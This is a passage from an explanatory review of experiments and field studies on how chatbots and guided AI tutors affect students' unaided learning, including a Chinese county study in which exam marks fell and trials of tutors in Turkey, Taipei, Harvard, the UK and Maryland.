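| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD |
| SAT-style reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD |

The first fractions experiment overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could still meet that cutoff if they had AI, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before the AI was available, and the loss fell by more than half, to 0.20 SD, which is close to the loss in Turkey.

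The results on persistence are less consistent. In all three experiments, people who had used AI skipped more of the unaided problems than people who hadn't: 20 percent compared with 11 in the first, 10 compared with 7 in the second, and 8 compared with 1 in the reading test. The gap in the second experiment could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. Students whose grades are at stake may be less willing to give up than adults paid a flat fee.

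In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with access to AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the unaided problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, which never had AI. Those who had ignored the AI solved 89 percent. These comparisons don't establish what caused the differences. People who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the control group, though neither group used it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Ability or motivation may also explain some of the gap between people who took answers and everyone else, although all the groups had scored similarly on the short pretest.

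Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on how the library works. The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower. This is about 15 percent of the available marks, although the paper gives 17 percent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

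The gap between programmers with and without AI was biggest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they got more practice. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
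| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the bottom row were the slowest and sent many messages, so they were working hard, but the assistant was doing the part that the quiz tested. The groups are very small, though, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking questions would have helped those who delegated everything.

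Participants in these experiments also don't always follow the rules. Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of people in their first pilot and 25 percent in their second used AI after being told not to. For the main study, they used a recruitment site that allowed screen recording. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help, so undetected AI use could have affected their results in either direction.

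### When an ordinary chatbot does no harm

Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found gains on unaided tests, even though the undergraduates with ChatGPT could ask it for full answers. The July 2026 version of their paper compares their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and reports an average gain of 0.18 SD. The losses often come from trials where AI could do the practice for the learner.

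Their own experiment helps explain why. The test covered facts and concepts, which students learned mainly by reading, so ChatGPT could draft the essay without replacing their main practice for the test. Students with AI also worked for about as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Turkey, by contrast, the chatbot solved the same kind of problem that was on the exam. At home, a student who finishes faster with AI can spend the saved time on something else.

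Even students who had ChatGPT do the work for them did no worse on the knowledge test a week later than students without AI. They scored 0.19 SD higher, which could be chance, while students who used it for explanations scored 0.29 SD higher. The split between the two groups of AI users is not very reliable. In the July version of the paper, 32 percent of AI users are in the group that outsourced the work, but in another version only 9 percent are.

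Newer models don't seem to change these results much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 is better at reasoning. The loss with GPT-5 in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment was about the same as with GPT-4 in Turkey.

### What students think they have learned

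In the Turkish trial, students filled in a short survey after each exam. Students who had used the answer-giving chatbot did worse than students with books, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better than students with books, but they hadn't. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more of their 30-minute exam for AI help than students without AI were. The difference was a little over two minutes for the answer-giving chatbot and nearly four for the guided tutor.

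Strong students may be no better at judging this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that high achievers were overconfident too. The 2024 working paper doesn't report students' beliefs separately by earlier grades, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

The students who reread in Roediger and Karpicke's study were overconfident for much the same reason. A passage or a solution is easy to follow while it is in front of you, and a student who already thinks she understands it has little reason to test herself.

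AI users don't always overrate their learning, however. Shen and Tamkin's programmers rated their learning lower when they had used AI, and they had in fact learned less. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their test scores by about 25 percentage points. Students who had used it guessed that it had raised theirs by about 4 points, close to the actual gain of 5. Using AI and then taking a test without it may give people a more realistic view of how much they learn, but the Turkish students did this four times and were still too optimistic.

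### Short sessions and the loss of the tool

One objection to these trials is that they measure the shock of losing a tool rather than a loss of learning. People who have just got used to an assistant may do badly when it is removed, then recover after a few more problems. Liu and colleagues' results are especially open to this objection because they removed the AI without warning and tested people on only three problems.

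Suddenly losing a tool could itself hurt performance, so two of the experiments also took a sidebar away from the control group. In the second fractions experiment, the sidebar showed worked solutions to the pretest and disappeared when the AI did. The AI group still did worse. The reading experiment used a similar sidebar with test-taking tips. But neither sidebar was much of a loss, since one repeated solutions people had already seen and the other gave only general advice.

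The Turkish trial provides better evidence on whether losing a tool is enough to lower scores. Students with the guided tutor also lost their tool before the exam, and they valued it more than other students valued the answer-giving chatbot, judging by how much exam time they would have given up for it. Yet they scored about the same as students with books. If losing the tool were enough to lower scores, theirs should have dropped too.

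What students can do without AI can matter even if they will always have it. In 2023 the argument was that people need skill to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and the Turkish students missed plenty. That argument is weaker for school maths now that models rarely get it wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that students need these skills even when the chatbot is right, because later skills build on earlier ones. A student who can't handle fractions will struggle to follow algebra, even with an assistant to explain it.

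The objection that the sessions were short is harder to answer. Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 15 minutes and Shen and Tamkin's about an hour, and both tested people straight afterwards. The Turkish trial lasted longer, but each exam covered only that day's topic. None of these trials shows whether the losses last, grow, or disappear once a student revises for a real exam.

Testing people immediately could make the losses look smaller than they are. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, people who reread a text were ahead of those who practised recalling it after five minutes but far behind after a week, so the harm from skipping practice may take days to show. But students might learn to use AI better with time, although those with the answer-giving chatbot showed little sign of improving over four sessions.

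The few trials with a later test have mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who used AI in their coursework had lasting losses. Contractor and Reyes found gains after a week. They also cite two other trials with gains of about 0.41 SD, one in writing cover letters after a day and one in programming after a week. The meta-analysis of university studies found no significant difference between short and long interventions.

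*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale at which people use AI, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. Exam records from a whole school system can narrow the gap between these two kinds of evidence. Strömberg and colleagues' data from China cover thirty months and show large losses in exam scores, but the students chose for themselves whether to use AI.

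## Thirty months of AI use in Chinese secondary schools

Strömberg and colleagues studied students who could use a chatbot at home whenever they liked, unlike those in the Turkish trial, who had one for four class sessions. Their data cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. The county has more than a million people and an annual economic output of just under $6,000 per person. They wrote the paper in early June 2026 and posted it online three weeks later, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20 of their exam scores*.

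The county's education bureau surveyed the students in late June 2025. It asked whether they used generative AI, for how many hours a week, and when they had started. Teachers told students to look up the registration date in each app before answering. The bureau also supplied monthly closed-book exam marks, weekly homework marks, and the time between a student opening an assignment online and handing it in.

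Almost no students reported using AI in September 2022, but about 80 percent did by June 2025. Use picked up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Students mostly used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, most commonly for maths (66 percent) and English (55 percent).

### How the comparison works

Strömberg and colleagues put all marks on a scale where 100 is the average for students who had not started using AI. A fall of 20 percent therefore means 20 points on this scale, whatever the student's own starting mark.

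They then applied difference-in-differences to each starting month separately. For students who started using AI in October 2024, for example, they compared the change in marks since September 2024 with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. Finally, they averaged the results across starting months.

The researchers analysed students separately by the month they started using AI, because pooling everyone would partly compare late starters with earlier starters whose marks were still falling. That can make the effect look smaller than it is.

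### Homework marks rose and exam marks fell

| Measure | AI users included | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | −19 minutes, from 64 to about 45 |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
| County-wide exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −23% |
| Zhongkao, the grade 9 entrance exam for senior high school | All users | −7% |
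| Zhongkao | Two years or more | −24% |
| Gaokao, the grade 12 entrance exam for college | All users | −7% |
| Gaokao | Two years or more | −18% |

Monthly exam marks hardly changed in the first month. The loss grew for about six months and levelled off at around 20 percent. Students in Turkey fell behind within a single session, but their chatbot already had the practice problems loaded. The Chinese students had to work out how to get an ordinary chatbot to do their homework, and the time they spent on it kept falling as they got better at this. Strömberg and colleagues think the missed learning also built up, because a student who skipped last month's practice is less ready for this month's lessons.

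Marks fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography, by 27 percent on average. They fell by 22 percent in science and maths, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. Most trials of AI in education test maths, programming or foreign languages, so they may miss the subjects in which marks fall most.

The entrance exams cover several years of material, so the losses took longer to appear. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material on that June's Zhongkao without AI. The full loss showed up only among students who had used AI for two years or more.

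Some accounts apply the two-year figures to all students. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that overall student performance fell by 24 percent on the high school entrance exam. The average AI user scored about 7 percent lower on that exam. Since 78 percent of the students who sat the two entrance exams used AI, the average score across all of them fell by between 5 and 6 percent.

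Strömberg and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole county by multiplying the average loss among users by the share of students using AI. By this measure, AI lowered the county's average monthly exam mark by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025. Many users had started too recently to show the full loss. If 80 percent of students kept using AI and all of them eventually lost 20 percent, the county average would fall by 16 percent.

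Strömberg and colleagues suggest that administrators reacted slowly to the county's fall of nearly 10 percent because the loss was small until the last year. Each teacher sees only one subject, and even among students who don't use AI, marks in a single subject drop by 20 percent or more in about 4 percent of cases. Parents and students see the whole drop, but it happens over six months, while homework marks rise.

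### The loss shrank over time

Students who had used AI for five months had lost about 25 percent in early 2023, but only about 16 percent in June 2025. To check whether this was because different kinds of students took up AI later, Strömberg and colleagues followed a fixed group of students who said they had started in October 2022. That group's loss shrank in much the same way. The researchers suggest that students or teachers were adapting.

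It is unclear what the October 2022 group was using at that time. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and students in mainland China could reach it only by getting round a ban. Doubao launched in August 2023. The students may have misremembered the date or counted an older kind of homework app.

The same doubt applies to the two-year losses on the entrance exams, because anyone who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started before Doubao existed. The doubt matters less for the 20 percent loss on monthly exams. AI use stayed low throughout 2023, so most of the users in that estimate probably started in 2024, when capable Chinese chatbots were easy to get.

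Even if the loss per user did shrink, the county average kept getting worse because the number of users grew much faster. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an earlier version of Riley's essay, also argues that newer tools could reverse the improvement. AI companies now market agents to students. These agents can complete a whole assignment on their own, which leaves the student even less to do than a chatbot does.

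### How the researchers identified outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues counted AI users as outsourcing their homework if they finished it in under 50 minutes, because students who didn't use AI nearly always needed at least that long. Non-users who spent longer did better on both homework and exams.

More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. They got very high homework marks, similar to what chatbots score on the same kind of question, and very low exam marks. Within this group, those who took 45 to 50 minutes had lower homework marks and much better exam marks than those who took less, as one would expect if they did part of the work themselves.

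The researchers counted anyone who took under 45 minutes as fully outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent were outsourcing and 50 percent were fully outsourcing. Including recent starters lowers the shares to 58 and 34 percent. *The 50 Percent Problem* says that about half of all students fully outsourced their homework, but Riley's later version correctly limits the claim to AI users after five months.

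AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework got about the same exam marks as non-users who spent the same time. The AI users got higher homework marks, so at least some of them used a chatbot for homework. If those students had learned much less as a result, they would have pulled the group's exam average down.

Since the users who kept doing the work lost little, the outsourcers must account for nearly all of the 20 percent average loss, which means they lost close to 25 percent. In this county, the users who kept doing the work showed no visible gain in exam marks over non-users.

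According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, The Economist concluded from the data that AI can boost learning productivity for students who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that AI users do as well as or better than others once study time is held constant. The claim that they do better depends on a spike in exam marks among AI users who spent 75 minutes or more on homework. Strömberg told the essay's author by email that this group consists of 20 students, each in a single month, and that none had used AI for more than five months.

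Holding study time constant also removes most of the effect that parents and teachers care about, because students lost marks mainly by doing less of the work. Richards's comparison can show whether students learn as much from an hour of homework with AI as from an hour without it, but most of the county's AI users spent less time on homework.

Students who said they used AI more also lost more. Those who reported up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30 percent. This fits with AI causing the losses, but students reported their hours only once, at the end of the study, and some may have used AI more because they were already falling behind.

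Boys lost 21.6 percent and girls lost 18.4 percent, a difference explained mostly by hours of use. Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 percent, compared with 17 percent in grades 10 to 12. Teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and tighter restrictions on AI use.

### High achievers lost the most

Strömberg and colleagues divided students into thirds by their exam marks in September 2022 and estimated the loss for each third. The top third lost 24 percent on monthly exams and the bottom third lost 16 percent. Among students who had used AI for two years or more, the top third lost 18 percent on the entrance exams and the bottom third lost 11 percent. These losses narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students, whereas in a trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more.

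The difference looks larger than it is because both losses are shares of the same overall mean. High achievers start with more points, so they have more to lose. In September 2022, the standard deviation of marks was about 11 points. If the marks followed a bell curve, the top third averaged about 111 and the bottom third about 87, which gives these rough results:

| Group | Mark before AI | Points lost | Mark after AI | Loss as a share of own mark |
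|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 111 | 24 | 87 | 22% |
| Bottom third | 87 | 16 | 71 | 18% |

High achievers lost only slightly more than low achievers in proportion to their own marks. But the gap between the groups shrinks by a third, from 24 points to 16. A typical high achiever who started using AI would end up level with a typical low achiever who never did.

The researchers don't establish why high achievers lost more. Outsourcers and other users had similar earlier marks, so high achievers were not much more likely to outsource. The exceptions were users with the very shortest and very longest homework times, who had both done better than average before AI. High achievers may have been learning more from their homework and so lost more by skipping it.

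High achievers also took up AI slightly more readily. Students in the top third were 3 percentage points more likely to use it than those in the bottom third, and users in the top third had started two to three months earlier. This adds to the total loss among high achievers, but it doesn't explain the difference between 24 and 16 percent, because those figures compare students the same number of months after starting.

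The result by prior achievement rests on less data than the main findings. The researchers had September 2022 marks for only 8,466 students, those in grades 9 and 12 by 2025. These marks cover a single month, when the students had only just started at their school. Some students would have been in the top third by luck and then slipped back, but this would have happened to non-users too, and the method compares users with non-users in the same third.

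The evidence that high achievers lose more is better for younger students than for older ones. In a separate calculation of entrance exam results covering all users, including recent ones, the top third lost about 7 points on the Zhongkao and the bottom third about 4.5. On the Gaokao, both groups lost about 5.5 points. One possible reason is that the Zhongkao, taken three years before the Gaokao, sends some students to vocational schools, so the bottom third of Gaokao students was probably stronger than the bottom third of their age group.

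The 24 percent loss is an average, and Strömberg and colleagues don't report results for high achievers who kept doing their own homework. Some of those students probably lost nothing and a few may have gained, but if so, there were too few of them to affect the results for any group the researchers examined. In this county, AI lowered the marks of the top third along with everyone else's.

### Could something other than AI explain the losses?

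Students chose whether to use AI, so the estimates depend on how comparable users and non-users were. Before they started using AI, future users' marks were within about 0.2 percent of other students' and followed the same trend, and the two groups had similar family backgrounds. Among grade 12 students, users and non-users had got almost identical marks on the Zhongkao in June 2022, before any of them could have used a chatbot.

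These checks rule out most long-standing differences between the groups, but not something that happened to students just as they started using AI, such as an illness or the parental migration in the World Bank article's example. The researchers reply that only five students not using AI saw their marks fall by 20 percent or more. That is hard to reconcile with a note in their appendix that there were only four falls of 12 percent or more in 212,370 observations, though both figures are tiny.

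It is surprising that so few students' marks dropped sharply, since a poor county of a million people must have some children whose parents have migrated for work. Averaging a student's marks over several subjects and months smooths out a lot of variation, which may be enough to explain the small number. Other researchers would need the raw data to be sure.

If students had reported starting to use AI later than they really did, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, but marks did not fall before then. If students had reported starting too early, for example by giving the date they opened an account they hardly used, the losses would appear to build up slowly. This could explain part of the six-month build-up without changing the size of the full loss.

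Some students may also have hidden their AI use, because the education bureau surveyed them through their teachers. Counting them as non-users would make AI look less harmful than it was. There can't have been many, because hardly any students who said they didn't use AI did their homework in under 50 minutes.

Another worry is that teachers set easier exams as their classes got weaker, or that students who used AI distracted those who didn't. On the county-wide exams, which were the same in every school, AI users lost 23 percent, slightly more than on their teachers' own exams. Students who never used AI did about as well in classes full of AI users as in classes with few.

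Two details in the appendix need explaining. The researchers report repeating their analysis with a larger comparison group that included students who hadn't started using AI yet. The results for homework marks, homework time and exam marks all match the originals to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students should have changed them at least slightly, so the check may not have run as intended. The background data also list about half of the families as earning less than 500 yuan (around $70) a month, which is implausibly low for this county. Neither detail undermines the main comparison, which barely changes when the researchers leave out the background data.

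The evidence on the entrance exams, the Zhongkao and Gaokao, is weaker. Students sit each exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether users' and non-users' marks had followed the same trend before AI use. Instead, they compared each student's entrance exam marks with their ordinary exam marks from the month before they started using AI. A second method, which adjusts for earlier marks and family background, gave an average loss of 5 to 6 percent, close to the 7 percent from the first method.

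In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast episode on the paper, Henkel (2026) notes that AI use was self-reported and homework time was measured indirectly, and adds that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The point about quality is fair for the monthly exams, which schoolteachers write and mark. It applies less to the entrance exams, which a provincial panel writes in isolation. Two graders mark each answer without knowing whose it is. With few exceptions, the subjects with the biggest losses on the monthly exams also had the biggest losses on the entrance exams.

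The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. Strömberg and colleagues call their 20 percent loss comparable to the 17 percent loss in Turkey, but the Turkish exams were so hard that 17 percent was only 5.4 marks out of 100. The Chinese students lost 0.84 standard deviations (SD) in maths, more than four times the Turkish loss of 0.19 SD. The better-known figure of 1.4 SD is for the average of all subjects.

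The students' marks also fell a lot relative to the time they saved. Doing homework a third faster freed up 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5 to 6 percent of the 42 to 44 hours they spent studying. Strömberg and colleagues offer two explanations. Homework is mostly practice, which teaches more per hour than listening in class and also helps students take in later lessons. And the platform timed only weekend homework, but students who outsourced that probably outsourced their weekday work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm either. Even if the true effect in maths were half the estimate, it would still be about twice the loss in Turkey.

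## What happens when an AI tutor guides instead of answering

In the Chinese county, AI users who still did their own homework got about the same exam marks as non-users. In Turkey, students with a guided tutor did about as well as students with books. Other trials have tested whether a better-designed tutor can raise attainment. Their results ranged from a doubling of what students learned in a lesson to a sizeable fall in grades.

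### How a guided tutor works

Most guided tutors run on the same kind of model as an ordinary chatbot. The difference is the text that the developer adds and the student never sees, such as the instructions in the Turkish trial to give small hints and hold back solutions. The model receives this text, along with the whole conversation so far, every time it writes a reply.

Developers also give the model information about the problem, so that it doesn't have to work out the answer while it teaches. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a tutor on Eedi, a British maths platform, that steps in when a student gets a multiple-choice question wrong. The model receives the question, the student's wrong answer, and notes on the misconception behind that answer. It is instructed to ask questions that help the student find the mistake.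 Google had also trained the model, LearnLM, for teaching. In a trial, human tutors reviewed the 3,617 messages it drafted and found factual errors in five.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a tutor for high school students learning Python in Taipei. One student had to write code that checks whether a number is odd, and asked how to solve the problem. The tutor asked what the student had tried. The student had no idea and wanted a hint, so the tutor suggested using the remainder. The student asked whether the code needed an "if", and the tutor said yes. When the student then asked for the answer, the tutor again asked what the student had tried.

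The tutor never gave that student the finished code, but a hint and a lucky guess supplied most of it. Another student, who had to remove an item from a list, used the same tutor differently. After the tutor pointed out a typing error, the student asked what one line of the code did and how two similar commands differ.

A student who is tired of hints can still ask ChatGPT for the full solution. Chung and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep students on their platform, but anyone with a phone can photograph the screen and get an answer from another chatbot in seconds.

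An AI tutor's questions can drive students away. In the Eedi trial, human tutors checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it, and 44 percent of their edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually because a student was losing patience. One tutor described students who had the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it.

### Choosing the next problem

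Most chatbot tutors wait for a question, and a student who is lost often doesn't know what to ask. Chung and colleagues therefore had their platform choose each student's next practice problem from four levels of difficulty.

To choose, the platform estimates how well the student did at the start of a topic, how good they could get by doing all the practice, and how quickly they improve. In programming, right and wrong answers are a poor guide to this, because even students who understand the idea rarely write working code on the first try. Instead, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made, counting changes like adding a missing check but not ones like adding spaces to a line. The platform also takes into account how well the student used the chatbot.

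The platform then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should leave the student most skilled, and assigns only the first problem in that sequence. After the student solves it, the platform updates its estimates and chooses again. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses each step based on its expected long-run result.

The five-month trial covered ten high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot. Half got problems chosen by the platform, and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On an in-person written exam without AI, the students whose problems the platform chose scored 0.15 SD higher. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. Similar numbers left each group.

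The trial shows that the choice of practice problems matters even when all students have the same AI help. It doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped, since both groups had it.

Chung and colleagues say that, by some estimates, the gain equals as much as six to nine months of schooling, which The Hechinger Report called "an eye-catching claim" for a five-month after-school course. Such conversions vary widely. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Accelerate equated a difference of 0.11 SD among users of another AI tutor with three extra months. At that rate, the Taipei gain would equal about four months.

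### Comparisons with teachers and human tutors

The largest gain was in a physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared a tutor built for the course with an active-learning class, where students spend most of the time working on problems rather than listening. Each student had one lesson of each kind, in random order. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), they learned about twice as much with the AI tutor. The blog Live in the Future puts the gain at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations among 194 students, who took 49 minutes with the AI tutor and 60 in class.

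That gain is several times what human tutoring usually produces, but the two figures aren't comparable. The Harvard students took their test right after a single lesson, and such a test shows the lesson's effect much more sharply than an exam on a year's work would. Nearly all of them would also count as high achievers in an ordinary school. The trial is good evidence that strong students can learn quickly from a guided tutor, but it can't show whether weaker students would.

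The Eedi trial compared AI and human tutors among 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The researchers randomly gave some students pre-written hints when they made a mistake and others a tutor by text chat. They randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to the AI tutor LearnLM with a human checking its messages.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
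|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 10-point lead over pre-written hints on the next topic is solid. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1-point deficit to a 12-point lead. The trial didn't test an AI tutor working alone. The supervising tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and students believed they were talking to a person, according to Oreopoulos and Low. A student who knows the tutor is a machine may give up on it sooner.

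*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working alone. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, were recruited to study for the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. They took a test, spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam, and then took a second test without help. The AI tutors had only light instructions, so the results reflect the models more than any particular tutor design.

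People with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the unrelated videos, or about two extra questions out of 27. This is roughly 0.38 standard deviations of the gains. The AI-tutored group gained 0.6 percentage points less than the human-tutored group. The researchers judged the two groups equivalent overall and in maths, but they couldn't establish equivalence in the verbal section, where the human-tutored group had the highest average.

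The best AI tutor beat the humans in five of seven subject areas, but the researchers picked the best of the 13 AI tutors separately in each area. The highest of many averages is usually high partly by luck, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

*StudentBench* also includes an exploratory result for the strongest quarter of people on the maths pre-test. Four of the five AI tutors with the highest average gains in this group were Google's Gemini models, led by Gemini 3.5 Flash. This compares AI tutors with one another, so it doesn't show whether strong students gained more than weak ones. The groups must also have been small, with only around 20 people per tutor if about half of the nearly 2,000 AI sessions were in maths. *StudentBench* had already excluded anyone with more than 24 of 27 right, because they had little room to improve.

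### Comparisons with ordinary study

Most students do homework without a tutor, so for them the relevant question is whether an AI tutor is better than studying alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Medly, a platform for the GCSE science exams, which English students take at about 16. Medly sets exam-style questions that need written answers, marks the answers by the exam board's criteria, and adjusts the difficulty. Students in Years 9 and 10 either did one 30-minute Medly activity a week for four weeks or spent the same time revising the same topic however they liked.

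The Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the control group 11.39, a gain of 0.33 SD from about two hours' work. But 31 percent of the 929 students who took the first test never took the final one, and more of these students were in the control group. If the control students who left were stronger than those who stayed, the true gain is smaller. Class teachers also approved the marks, and they may have known which students had used Medly.

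*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a German study of 334 university students preparing for an exam from a textbook. Students given an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first, so limiting access to AI doesn't always help.

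The longest trial produced the smallest gain. For two school years at 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low gave students in randomly chosen grades the practice website Khan Academy and its guided tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often used practice software without AI. Students assigned to Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Khan Academy practice without AI produces about the same gain per hour, so the tutor may have added nothing. Students messaged Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

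*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI help can add to the benefits of ordinary practice software, depending on how the software uses it. Setting students a goal of three correct answers in a row didn't by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining that goal with AI help gave the most promising results, though these were only borderline.

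The table puts comparisons with good teaching first and those with no teaching on the subject last.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Length | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | An active-learning class | One lesson of each kind | About twice the gain |
| LearnLM Team | An expert human tutor, by chat | May to June 2025 | +5.5 points, could be chance |
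| Northcutt and colleagues | An expert human tutor, by video | One hour | −0.6 points, equivalent |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial lessons | Two school years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Harrison and colleagues | Their own choice of revision | Four weeks | +0.33 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | A textbook | One study period | +0.23 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | One hour | +6.2 points |

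The last row shows only that an hour of tutoring beats an hour of doing something else. The Taipei trial isn't in the table because both of its groups had the AI tutor.

### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built its own AI tutor, the Virtual Study Assistant, and tried it in a few dozen classes. The university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* quotes an official who called the early anecdotal reports "pretty good". Before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, the provost asked university researchers to test it.

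In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial they ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from maths and biology to the humanities. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would add an AI assistant to their course pages. Students in the other classes had no assistant. When a student asked a question, the software searched the slides, readings and video transcripts the instructor had selected and passed the relevant parts to GPT-4o, which wrote an answer.

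Among classes teaching the same course, students whose instructors added the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower, which would move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Their homework marks were the same or lower.

Students with the assistant also did less on the course website. In the same-course comparison, they viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Participation in online activities (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) fell by 0.90 SD. Students who used the assistant were more likely to say they asked their instructor fewer questions than were classmates who didn't use it. Grades fell more than twice as much among students who were the first in their family to go to college.

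The provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had no clear findings, and the university has put the wider launch on hold.

### Why the Maryland result was different

In most of the classes, the assistant gave students answers directly, which was its default. Instructors could choose a mode that led students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. The trial therefore tested something closer to a chatbot that gave answers using the course materials than to a guided tutor.

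This doesn't explain the lower grades, though, because only about 15 percent of students with access used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it for a single session (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If these users accounted for the whole 0.37 SD loss, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average. That would take a median student almost to the bottom of the class, which a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do.

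If the effect is real, most of it must have been on students who never opened the assistant. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026), a newsletter article critical of AI in schools, reports that their grades fell too, and that an official AI tool may have made using AI seem more acceptable. Students could then have turned to other chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the trial couldn't observe. But having a chatbot do the homework usually raises homework marks, as it did in China, and homework marks at Maryland didn't rise. Instructors could also have changed how they taught because the assistant was there to answer questions.

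Chance is another possible explanation. The trial had thousands of students, but the researchers randomised instructors, and there were only 30 of them. An instructor who marks harshly lowers a whole class's grades, and one who sets fewer quizzes lowers its recorded participation. With so few instructors, random assignment can easily put more such instructors in one group. That would help explain why the biggest fall was in online activities, which the instructor designs.

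The October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, concludes that an AI tutor may "displace" existing learning activities. The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference adds "access" to the title and uses "reduce" instead of "displace". This more cautious wording is easier to defend because few students used the tool.

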